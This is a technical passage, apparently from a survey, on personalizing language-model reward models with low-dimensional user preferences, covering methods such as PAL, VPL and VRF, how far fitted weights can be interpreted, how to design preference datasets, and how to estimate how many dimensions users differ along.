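The first term is the same for everybody, so $K$ components let users differ along $K-1$ dimensions. The earlier example had four users, whose signed weights for length and formality were (1, 1) for Ana, (−1, 1) for Ben, (2, 0) for Chloe and (0, −1) for Dev. Three nonnegative components can describe them all: Chloe's taste, Dev's taste, and a third taste with weights (−3, 5). Ana is 80% Chloe and 20% the third taste, while Ben is two-thirds Dev and one-third the third taste. None of the four users holds the third taste, which is included only so that the triangle formed by the three tastes contains all of them.

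A new user with weights (−1, −1) falls outside this triangle, but the signed form can describe that user exactly. The nonnegative form, however, keeps the estimate within the range of the components even after only one or two answers, with no penalty to tune. That is an advantage if the training users cover the population well.

### Ideal points

In a weighted sum, if a component measures length and a user's weight on it is positive, longer is always better. Many people would rather have an answer of moderate length. Ideal-point models, which go back to the psychologist Clyde Coombs in 1950, give each user a favourite position and lower the reward with distance from it. If $\ell$ is the length of a response in hundreds of words and $p_u$ is the user's ideal length, the reward might be

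$$-(\ell-p_u)^2 = -\ell^2 + 2p_u\,\ell - p_u^2$$

A user with $p_u=3$ prefers 300 words to both 100 and 900.

The right-hand side is still a weighted sum. The term $-p_u^2$ is the same for every response, so it cancels when responses are compared. The remaining components are $\ell^2$, which has weight −1 for every user, and $\ell$, whose weight varies by user. In general, ideal points in $m$ dimensions correspond to $m+1$ components, and users differ in their weights on only $m$ of them. A flexible weighted sum can therefore also represent ideal lengths if it learns the extra component.

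Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, place each user among $K$ prototypes. In the fixed variant, PAL-A, the user's ideal point is a mixture of prototype points $p_k$, with weights that are nonnegative and sum to one:

$$r_u(x,y) = -\Big\lVert f(x,y) - f\Big(\sum_k w_{uk}\,p_k\Big)\Big\rVert^2$$

The function $f$, a small neural network shared by all users, learns which responses count as similar. Training starts from random values. For each batch of comparisons, it computes the users' ideal points and their distances to the responses, then adjusts $f$, the prototypes and the weights together. For a new user, training adjusts only the $K$ weights. A user who hasn't answered anything yet can start with the average weights.

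Chen and colleagues show that if $f$ is linear, the difference between two rewards is linear in $w$, apart from a term common to all users. Adaptation is then convex, as in the weighted sum. In practice they use a two-layer network for $f$, so the weights pass through a nonlinear function and adaptation may not be convex. For the linear case, they also prove that the number of comparisons needed from each training user grows with $K$ and not with the embedding width $D$. The proof assumes at least on the order of $D^2$ users, which is about 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A dataset of 1,500 people is far below that.

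In the prompt-dependent variant, PAL-B, each prototype is a function $g_k$ that takes the prompt and returns a target direction:

$$r_u(x,y) = f(y)\cdot\sum_k w_{uk}\,g_k(x)$$

A prototype can reward length on a technical question and something else on a birthday card, which helps with users like Elif, who cares about length only on technical questions. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of the weighted sum, with $\phi_k(x,y)=g_k(x)\cdot f(y)$. Both variants are limited to nonnegative weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to users outside the range of the learned prototypes.

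### Codes inferred from a user's choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, abandon the weighted sum. In their method, VPL, a user is a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, and the reward $r(x,y,z)$ can be any function that a neural network can learn. A second network, the encoder, takes a set of the user's comparisons $D_u$ and outputs a probability distribution $q$ for the code. Training maximizes

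$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log P(\text{choices}\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favours codes that predict the user's choices well. The second penalises the distance between the user's distribution and a shared prior $p(z)$, which helps keep the codes from being more specific than the choices justify. For a new user, the developer runs the encoder once, without further fitting.

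A code with one number can capture preferences that a weighted sum needs many components to approximate. For example, the reward $e^{ab}$ from the previous section depends on a single user trait $a$, but a weighted sum needed five components to approximate it closely. The length of $z$ is therefore not comparable with $K$. The drawback of this flexibility is that extra answers help only as far as the encoder has learned to use them. Bose and colleagues found that VPL improved little as new users supplied more examples.

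Poddar and colleagues also warn that binary choices contain little information about the scale of a user's rewards. If the scale varies widely between users, training one language model to serve them all becomes harder. The researchers therefore use a pairwise classification scheme to keep rewards within bounds. Signed weights can also grow large, which raises the same problem.

A more serious failure is posterior collapse, which *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identified in VPL. If the encoder outputs the prior for everyone, the second term is zero, the code contains no information, and the method reverts to a single reward model. The paper suggests that this happens because noisy choices about complex texts are hard to compress into a useful code, and because the reward network can already predict many choices from the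 prompt and responses alone.

The paper also describes a check that developers can run on their own encoders. They reverse all of a user's choices, as if the user had the opposite taste, and run the encoder again. On a simple dataset called Pets, the mean of a working encoder's distribution moved to its mirror image while the variance stayed the same. If the mean doesn't move, the encoder has probably collapsed.

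Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, keep the encoder but return to the weighted sum. Their objection to earlier weighted sums is that they treat every user's weights as equally certain. In their method, VRF, the encoder turns each comparison $i$ into a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and then combines them, giving more weight to the more certain ones:

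$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

For example, if one comparison gives an estimate of 0 with variance 1 for the user's position and another gives 3 with variance 2, the combined estimate is 1 with variance 2/3. Each reward component also has a normal distribution in the same space, and the user puts more weight on components whose distributions are closer to the user's. These weights are again nonnegative and sum to one.

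VRF also makes its predictions more cautious when the components disagree. Let $m$ be the weighted average of the component differences for a comparison, and $v$ their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

With two equally weighted components that favour the first response by 3 and −1, $m$ is 1 and $v$ is 4, so the correction lowers the predicted probability that the first response is preferred from 73% to 65%. The correction divides $m$ by a positive number, which never changes which response the model favours. It can therefore improve accuracy only through training, where it reduces the influence of comparisons on which the components disagree.

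VRF handles scarce data better than it handles inconsistent users. The formula for $\sigma_u^2$ contains the individual variances but not the means, so two comparisons with means 0 and 3 give the same certainty as two with mean 0 and the same variances. A user whose choices conflict can therefore look as predictable as one whose choices agree. The weighted sum also captures uncertainty better than Lee and colleagues suggest. PReF measures it with the matrix $H$, although it uses $H$ only to choose questions.

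### Directions from pooled comparisons

All of these methods require a record of which choices came from the same person. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a basis without that information. For each comparison, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one to get a difference vector $d$. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They use each direction as a reward component in what they call a decomposed reward model.

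The justification for using PCA is that the best direction $w$ for a penalized reward model should approximately satisfy $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences between chosen and rejected responses, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $c$ is a constant. This would make $w$ one of the PCA directions. But the constant works out to $c=-1/4$, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w=0$. The derivation also assumes that the differences average zero. Subtracting their average to ensure this removes what distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones on average.

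People's choices barely affect the PCA directions, and only through the average that PCA subtracts. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a comparison changes $d$ to $-d$ but leaves $dd^{\top}$, from which PCA computes the directions, unchanged. PCA therefore finds the ways in which responses differ, whether or not people disagree about them. If responses vary greatly in length, length can be the first component even if nobody cares about it. PCA is more likely to find useful dimensions when the embeddings come from a trained reward model, as in most of Luo and colleagues' experiments, because such embeddings probably already emphasize qualities that people care about.

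To adapt to a new user, Luo and colleagues compute the loss $L_k$ of each direction on the user's comparisons and set the weights in proportion to $e^{-L_k}$. This has two weaknesses:

- The weights are always positive. PCA leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so Luo and colleagues note that developers must consider both a direction and its opposite.
- The weights can be nearly equal. Suppose that one of 100 directions has a loss of 0.3 and the others do no better than guessing, with a loss of 0.69. The good direction gets only about 1.5% of the total weight.

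Fitting signed weights to the same directions by logistic regression would avoid both problems. The method is still useful when a dataset has no user identifiers, because it can find candidate directions in hundreds of thousands of comparisons. But those directions aren't evidence of how users differ until someone tests them on identified users.

### What the fitted numbers mean

The freedom to mix components, which the four-user example illustrated, has a compact form when the components are linear in an embedding $e(x,y)$. Let the matrix $V$ contain one column for each component. For any invertible matrix $R$,

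$$r_u = e^{\top}Vw_u = e^{\top}(VR)(R^{-1}w_u)$$

Replacing $V$ by $VR$ and $w_u$ by $R^{-1}w_u$ changes no prediction, so a single column has no meaning of its own.

This ambiguity can undermine conclusions about users as well as components. Ana's weights (1, 1) are closer to Chloe's (2, 0) than to Ben's (−1, 1). Multiplying all length scores by ten and dividing all length weights by ten leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, but it moves Ana to (0.1, 1), Chloe to (0.2, 0) and Ben to (−0.1, 1), so Ana is now closer to Ben. A developer who groups users by their fitted weights may therefore get groups that depend entirely on an arbitrary choice of scale.

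Shenfeld and colleagues penalize user weights partly to fix the scale. This penalty can't do so alone, because dividing all weights by ten and multiplying all components by ten cuts it by 99% without changing the fit. Penalizing the components as well would fix the scale, but the components could still rotate freely. Scale also matters for new users, since a given $\beta$ constrains their fit less when the component scores are large, so developers should put the scores on a standard scale before comparing penalties.

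Requiring nonnegative weights that sum to one reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In the example with three components, any larger triangle that contains the same users fits equally well.

Even the span can be recovered only if the training users' preferences vary enough. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for the weighted sum, assuming that users' weights are well spread over all $K$ dimensions. If every training user values length and formality equally, only the sum of the two can be learned from the data, and the basis will fail for a new user who cares only about length.

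Only quantities that stay the same under every choice of $R$ are safe to interpret. These include the reward gap between two responses for a given user, the predicted choice, and the population direction as a complete reward function. To compare two users, a developer can check how closely their predicted reward gaps agree on a fixed set of comparisons. To find out whether the model has learned about formality, the developer can test whether *some combination* of the components reproduces a formality score. The sign, order or name of a single component is not safe to interpret because it depends on $R$, and the same is true of a statement such as "60% of users value component 2".

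### Which form to start with

A signed weighted sum with a separate population term is the best starting point for testing the low-dimensional assumption. Setting the individual terms to zero leaves a single reward function to compare against, adapting to a user is a convex problem, and $K$ counts the dimensions along which users differ. The other forms suit more specific cases.

| Form | What a user is | What it cannot represent | When to choose it |
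|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weighted sum (Shenfeld and colleagues; Barreto and colleagues) | $K$ weights of either sign | Tastes outside the span | To test the assumption, or when users may have opposite tastes |
| Nonnegative weighted sum (Bose and colleagues) | $K$ shares that sum to one | Users outside the range of the components | Training users cover the population, and new users answer very few questions |
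| Ideal point, PAL-A (Chen and colleagues) | A point among $K$ prototypes | Ideals outside the range of the prototypes | People want a moderate amount of something |
| Prompt-dependent target, PAL-B (Chen and colleagues) | A mixture of $K$ targets that vary with the prompt | Targets outside the range of the prototypes | What people want depends on the prompt |
| Latent code, VPL (Poddar and colleagues) | A distribution over codes | Individual differences of any kind, if the code collapses | Weighted sums fit poorly and each user supplies many comparisons |
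| Pooled directions (Luo and colleagues) | Positive shares of fixed directions | Dislike of a direction whose opposite is missing | The data has no user identifiers |
| Weights with uncertainty, VRF (Lee and colleagues) | A normal distribution, converted into $K$ shares | Users outside the range of the components; uncertainty due to conflicting choices | Users differ greatly in how much data they supply |

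## Collecting comparisons that can reveal shared dimensions

Any model can find only the dimensions that show up in its data. The dataset has to record who made each choice. Several people need to judge the same pairs, each person needs to judge enough pairs, and people need to answer some questions twice. The responses being compared also have to differ in ways that people disagree about.

### What anonymous choices leave open

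As the earlier 51-49 example showed, anonymous choices between two responses look the same whether people disagree or are nearly indifferent, and collecting more of these choices does not separate the two cases. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and every pairing splits people 50-50. Everyone may be guessing, or half the people may rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Personalization can help only in the second case.

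Identifiers solve this problem if each person judges at least two pairs. Everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C if the groups have opposite rankings, but only half of them do if people are guessing. Asking people to pick the best of all three responses works even without identifiers, because people who guess pick B a third of the time, while people with the opposite rankings never do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarizes the general argument of Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) that binary labels can mix the signals of groups with different preferences, and that separating those signals takes additional structure or richer feedback, such as ternary preferences.

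*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous choices also cannot determine the average reward across users. Suppose the first response's reward is 1 higher than the second's for 80% of users and 5 lower for the other 20%. The second response then has the higher average reward, but by the Bradley-Terry formula, people pick the first 59% of the time. They would also pick it 59% of the time if its reward were 0.35 higher for every user, and in that case the first response would have the higher average.

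Forcing a choice also hides whether people have a preference at all. A 60-40 split could mean that everybody has a firm preference, or that 20% of people prefer the first response and the other 80% have no preference and pick at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats these as two separate sources of disagreement, which can occur together. Letting people answer "no preference" helps separate them.

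Rater identifiers are no use when each rater supplies only one label, because no two labels share an identifier.

### Repeated questions and the noise ceiling

People do not always repeat their own choices, and no model can predict the part that changes at random. Let $p$ be the probability that a user picks the response that he or she favours. If the user judges the same pair twice, independently, the two choices match with probability

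$$R = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

If users repeat 80% of their choices and every item is equally noisy, the probability $p$ that a user chooses the response they favour is $(1+\sqrt{0.6})/2$, or about 0.89. A perfect model would always predict the favoured response and be right about 89% of the time, which is the noise ceiling.

Noise usually varies between items, which lowers the ceiling on accuracy. Suppose users are certain about 60% of items and choose at random on the other 40%. They still repeat 80% of their choices, but a perfect model predicts only 80% of them correctly. This is the lowest possible ceiling for an 80% repeat rate. The highest is about 89%, which occurs when every item is equally noisy.

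Repeats are more informative when several people judge the same pair. Let $A$ be the probability that two different users, picked at random, make the same choice, and let $p_u$ now be the probability that user $u$ picks the first response. Averaged over pairs,

$$R - A = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_u(p_u)$$

The right-hand side measures stable disagreement. If people agree with each other as often as they agree with themselves, there is no stable disagreement for individual weights to predict.

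For example, suppose $R$ is 80% and $A$ is 68%. In the simplest population with these figures, 89% of users favour the same response in each pair, 11% favour the other one, and everybody follows their own taste 89% of the time. The best single model for all users predicts 80% of choices correctly, and the best individual models predict 89%, so perfect personalization gains about nine percentage points. A method with a few shared dimensions can capture only part of that gain, because some stable preferences concern a single item, like the idiosyncratic views in the survey of policy questions.

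Few studies have measured repeat choices between language-model responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The formulas above would put the noise ceiling between 68% and 80%, but there are two reasons for caution:

- With so few comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.
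- The participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be near-ties that a forced choice would have counted as matches half the time.

Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, and the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the participant had called one response "much better". When noise varies between pairs in this way, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is nearer the low end of its possible range. Dropping slight preferences raises the ceiling, but the remaining pairs no longer represent all the choices users face.

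People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. If larger samples confirm that people perceive differences between responses consistently, much of the noise in preferences comes from deciding what to value.

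Good figures for agreement between raters are also hard to find, and some concern other kinds of judgement. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked annotators whether statements about a user, such as "user prefers bullet-points", followed from the user's conversations. Cohen's kappa was 0.314, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When people and language models judged which of these statements should affect an answer, people agreed with each other more than they agreed with the models. Developers therefore can't safely use language models in place of human raters to measure how much people disagree.

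Half of the repeat questions should reverse the order of the responses, because someone who always picks the response on the left will repeat every choice if the order stays the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates consistency over time from consistency under reordering and rewording. It interprets a repeat rate near 50% as a sign that the annotator probably has no real attitude to the items. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers attribute to indecision. Disagreement on such items is therefore weak evidence of different tastes.

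### More raters or more labels from each

A fixed budget can pay for many raters who each label a few pairs, or for a few raters who each label many. Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice for $m$ raters, drawn at random from the population, who each label $n$ pairs. They take a fixed model, scale its loss to lie between 0 and 1, and bound the gap between its average loss on the labels and its average loss over the whole population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no larger than

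$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $W$ is how much the loss varies between labels from the same rater, averaged over raters, and $B$ is how much the average loss varies between raters. As $n$ grows, $W/n$ approaches zero but $B$ stays the same, so the bound approaches a minimum that only adding raters can lower.

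Suppose $W$ is 0.09, $B$ is 0.01, and the budget is 10,000 labels. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the bound for three ways of dividing them is:

| Raters ($m$) | Labels per rater ($n$) | Variance term, $W/n + B$ | Variance term divided by $m$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0109 | 0.000109 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0190 | 0.000019 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1000 | 0.000010 | 0.009 |

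With a fixed label budget, collecting fewer labels per rater makes the variance term larger but leaves more raters to average over. Dividing by $m$ turns $W/n$ into $W/(nm)$, which is the same however the budget is split, and turns $B$ into $B/m$, which shrinks as raters are added. With 100 raters, unlimited labels from each would only lower the bound from 0.043 to 0.042.

Barreto and colleagues note that the bound is smallest with one label per rater, but this would be a bad design for learning individual preferences because the data would be effectively anonymous. The bound applies to a model that already has weights for every user, so it doesn't account for estimating them. To cover new users, Barreto and colleagues treat adaptation as part of the model, so each user must supply further examples for estimating the weights.

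Ten answers give only a rough estimate of one person's weights. If a user's weight on a component is 1 and each question offers two responses whose scores on that component differ by 1, the user picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Ten such answers estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.7, and 100 answers reduce it to about 0.2. If the ten questions are instead split evenly across five components, the user's two answers about a given component both indicate the correct sign of the weight 53% of the time, disagree 39% of the time, and both indicate the wrong sign 7% of the time.

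Data from many such users can still produce a good basis, since the errors in their weights partly cancel. But predictions for any one user depend on that user's own weights. Collecting ten labels from each of 500 people and 100 from each of another 50 is a sensible compromise. The larger group provides variety, and data from the smaller group can show whether predictions for a person improve with more of their labels.

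Researchers can test whether a dataset has enough data per user by adding an artificial preference to it. Eldagla and colleagues added one to the embeddings of PRISM's responses, and held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough labels per person to reveal a preference that strong. A weaker preference could still go undetected, as the researchers acknowledge. So could a preference about a quality that hardly varies across the original responses.

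### Raters whose tastes differ

More raters help only if their tastes vary in enough directions. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, expresses this requirement with the matrix

$$G = \text{average over users of } w_u w_u^{\top}$$

In the earlier example, every training user values length and formality equally. If their weights are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1), every entry of $G$ is 2, so its rank is one. For a change $g$ to a response's component scores, $g^{\top}Gg$ is the average squared change in users' rewards. Adding a point for length and removing one for formality gives $g = (1, -1)$ and $g^{\top}Gg = 0$. No user's reward changes, so users' choices can't show whether the component scores are wrong in this way. If $G$ has full rank, any change to the scores alters at least one user's reward.

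Full rank is sufficient but not necessary for Kang's user-diversity condition. The condition requires only that users' weights span the directions in which an error could change which response is best for some user. Other errors don't harm these users because they never change a recommendation.

Kang measures harm by regret, the reward a user loses when the system recommends the response it rates highest instead of the user's true favourite. In each round of the online setting, the system offers responses, records a choice and refits its model. Kang proves that when the diversity condition holds, the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. When the condition fails, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

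Kang's other assumptions already rule out failure, which makes the result about failure less informative. They require each user's best response to beat the runner-up by at least a fixed margin under every candidate model. They also require the candidate models to form a compact set, which prevents a sequence of models from becoming ever harder to distinguish while still recommending different responses. Under these assumptions, any two models whose recommendations differ enough to cause regret also predict measurably different choices, so enough data from the existing users will distinguish them. Kang's guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset relies on the same assumptions but not on diversity.

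The theorems also cover only a fixed, finite set of users, but a lack of diversity poses the greatest risk to new users, such as someone who cares only about length.

Kang's online simulations used ten users, ten components, and 100 prompts with 100 candidate responses for each user. Most of the regret came early. In one of the three runs, total regret reached 37,805 within 200,000 rounds and did not rise over the next 200,000. In the other two, it rose by less than 1%. All the simulated populations were diverse, so these runs don't test what happens without diversity. Each user also supplied about 40,000 comparisons, far more than any real person would give.

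When a developer computes $G$ from fitted weights to check diversity in real data, estimation errors point in all directions and can give the matrix full rank even when people's true tastes would not. To reduce this problem, the developer can hold the basis fixed, estimate each rater's weights twice from separate halves of that rater's labels, and average the products of the two estimates, so that independent errors tend to cancel. The raters don't measurably differ in directions where the result remains near zero.

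### Responses that people can disagree about

Even a diverse panel cannot reveal preferences along a dimension if the responses they compare don't differ on it. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose between responses written to express opposite values, such as religious and traditional values versus secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers sampled four ordinary responses from a language model, in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security.

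They then tested how much this matters for training. They used GPT-4o to relabel PRISM's comparisons as if every rater cared about a single value, and trained models on the new labels. The models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses beat the untrained ones only about half the time, according to the same GPT-4o judge. The researchers then replaced the responses with sets from a model that had been asked for four responses representing "diverse values". Models fine-tuned on these sets won about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same standard throughout, so the difference came from the responses.

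Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. But deliberately contrasting responses can reveal disagreements that would rarely arise among the answers a deployed model gives. Asking the model for diverse values may also produce little variation in humour or layout. The number of dimensions a study finds therefore depends partly on what the researchers asked the model to vary.

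### Four datasets and what they can test

The table compares four datasets against the four claims: (a) the sampled users' rewards have low rank, (b) the basis covers new users, (c) a user's weights stay the same across prompts and tasks, and (d) a few answers are enough to place a new user.

| Dataset | Users | Judgements per user | People judging the same items | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
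| PRISM | 1,500 | Median of 19 | One per prompt | (b); (a) and (d) if the effects are strong |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 67 | At least 10 on each of 2,582 prompts | (a), (b) and (d); (c) in part |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 | About 4,000 | Not stated by Bose and colleagues | (a) and (d), for one task |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated, any number | Any number | All, if the developer wishes | None for real people |

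Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The best-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. Participants received no guidelines about what makes a good answer. This is an advantage here because guidelines would suppress the differences in preference that a personalized model is meant to capture.

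PRISM's main weakness is that participants wrote their own prompts, which makes their tastes hard to separate from their topics. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and people outside the United States asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Some participants did ask the same question. For example, Kirk and colleagues found a group of prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious participants asking whether God exists. In groups of matching prompts like this one, people's preferences still differed.

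Two other features limit which dimensions PRISM can show. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so a taste for long answers has little chance to appear. After the opening turn, both answers come from the same model and are more alike. Four different slider scores yield six pairs, but a one-point gap on a 100-point scale may be noise. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of five points when they ranked the models.

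Community Alignment, collected by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, fixes several of these problems. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four responses to both set prompts and prompts they wrote themselves. For the opening turn, the researchers generated three of the four responses by negatively correlated sampling. Each choice gives three pairs, so the median annotator supplies about 200. However, two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, so a study that needs English text and many pairs per person can use far fewer of them. Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 English-speaking users from those with at least 50 usable pairs, and the sampled users had a median of 225 pairs each. To test claim (c), a researcher could estimate weights from the set prompts and predict choices on the annotators' own prompts.

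In the Reddit TLDR data, workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues used the worker identifiers to separate the raters and kept the 40 who had made at least 50 comparisons. This dataset has more data per real person than any other here, so it is the best one for measuring how accuracy grows with the number of answers. But 40 workers are too few to represent a population, and Bose and colleagues trained on only 20 of them, so their basis could not reveal more than 20 dimensions. People also have less to disagree about in a summary than in advice.

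PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts, each with responses from eight language models, and scores for every response from ten reward models. Bose and colleagues created simulated users by averaging the ten scores with random weights, so claim (a) is true by construction, with at most ten dimensions. The simulated users always answer consistently, and each comparison pairs a user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, so the choices are unusually clear. The ten reward models also tend to agree. Before using them as separate raters, Barreto and colleagues had to discard every example on which two or fewer of the models disagreed with the majority. PersonalLLM is useful for checking that an estimator works when its assumptions hold.

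Repeated questions are not among the listed features of PRISM or Community Alignment. Without repeated questions, researchers can't tell whether a held-out accuracy of 65% is close to the noise ceiling or far below it. Collecting them would be cheap, because ten repeats from each of 300 people would be enough to estimate the repeat rate to within about two percentage points.

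## Estimating how many dimensions are needed

After collecting comparisons, developers have to choose a number of dimensions $K$ that is large enough to express users' tastes but small enough for a new user's few answers to determine the weights. They can look for a bend in the singular values of the table of answers, compare those values with the ones from shuffled data, test models of different sizes on held-out choices, or calculate an effective rank.

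### Singular values and the elbow

Shenfeld and colleagues start their training with a table of choices that has users as rows and pairs of responses as columns. We can code a choice of the first response as 1 and of the second as −1. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this table into a sum of layers. Each cell in a layer is the product of one number for the user and one number for the pair, so the layer has rank one. A layer's singular value measures its size, and the squares of all the singular values add up to the sum of the table's squared cells.

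Suppose 100 users judge the same 400 pairs, and every pair splits them evenly. The squares of the cells add up to 40,000. If the singular values are 80, 50, 36, 26, 25, 25 and so on, the largest layer accounts for 80²/40,000, or 16%, of the total. The values fall steeply, then flatten from the fourth onwards. Statisticians call this bend the elbow and count the values before it, which gives three dimensions here.

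Most pairs don't split people evenly. If nearly everyone prefers the same responses, the largest layer describes what users have in common. Subtracting each column's average before the SVD removes most of this agreement, so the remaining layers describe differences between users.

The elbow method works well when a few dimensions are much stronger than the rest. If each dimension is only slightly weaker than the one before, the curve has no clear bend, and two people can choose different numbers of dimensions from the same plot.

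### Comparison with shuffled answers

A table of coin flips also has declining singular values. With $U$ users and $M$ pairs, the largest singular value is close to $\sqrt{U}+\sqrt{M}$, which is 30 for a table the size of the one above. A developer therefore needs to know which values are larger than chance would produce.

Parallel analysis, a method from factor analysis, randomly reassigns the answers in each column among the users who judged that pair. This keeps the share of users who picked each response but breaks any connection between one user's answers to different pairs. The method computes the singular values of the shuffled table, then repeats the shuffle and computation a few hundred times. It counts the real singular values in order, stopping before the first that fails to exceed 95% of the shuffled values in the same position. In the example, the shuffled tables would give values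 of about 30, 29, 29 and 28, so the first three real values pass and the fourth, 26, does not.

The shuffling method determines what the test can show. Eldagla and colleagues reversed each recorded choice with probability one half and refitted their model. The refitted population direction predicted 51% of held-out choices on PRISM and 50% on Community Alignment, compared with 63% and 71% for the direction fitted to the real choices. The real choices therefore contain information, but all of it could be agreement among users, because random reversals destroy both what users share and how they differ. Reassigning answers within columns preserves this agreement.

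Within-column shuffling has no effect if each pair has only one judge, as in the original PRISM data. If some users always pick the response on the left, and the table always lists that response first, the test will also wrongly count this habit as a preference dimension.

### Held-out likelihood

A more direct method is to fit models with $K = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ and see which best predicts held-out choices. At $K=0$ the model contains only the population direction. Shenfeld and colleagues split their data by both user and prompt, which suits this purpose. They learn the components from the training users, estimate each new user's weights from comparisons on the training prompts, and test the predictions on held-out prompts.

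Log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's actual choice, is a better score than accuracy for choosing the number of dimensions $K$. If a better model raises that probability from 55% to 75%, log-likelihood improves but accuracy stays the same, because both models predicted the choice correctly. Log-likelihood therefore makes small differences between neighbouring values of $K$ easier to detect.

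Shenfeld and colleagues compared the held-out method with the elbow on PRISM prompts. They scored each $K$ by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks comparisons by the probability that the user picks the first response, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. With 40 answers from each new user, AUC improved little beyond six components, which is also about where the elbow appeared in the singular values of the training table. The researchers suggest that developers could use the elbow to choose $K$ without training a model for each value.

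This is encouraging, but both methods used the same simulated answers. GPT-4o simulated about 1,500 PRISM participants from their survey profiles, and 50 of these simulated users judged each of 2,262 response pairs. The researchers had selected controversial prompts and rewritten one response in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant. The estimate of six dimensions therefore describes how GPT-4o's answers varied between profiles. The real participants' preferences may vary along more or fewer dimensions.

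Random starting values can also distort a search over $K$. When Eldagla and colleagues tuned their penalties, changing only the starting values moved validation accuracy by about three percentage points, while neighbouring penalty settings differed by about a tenth of a point. They used the same starting values for every setting to avoid choosing one by luck. Models with different $K$ have different numbers of parameters and can't share starting values exactly, so a developer should train several models at each $K$ from different starting values and compare the average accuracies.

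### Effective rank

Effective rank summarizes all the singular values in one number, which need not be whole. Divide each singular value $s_i$ by their sum to get a share $p_i$, and calculate

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The bracketed sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and a single nonzero value gives 1.

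For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The entropy is 1.75 × ln 2, so the effective rank is $2^{1.75}$, or 3.4. Some researchers use shares of the *squared* singular values, which gives an effective rank of 2.3 for the same table. Anyone reporting an effective rank should state which version they used.

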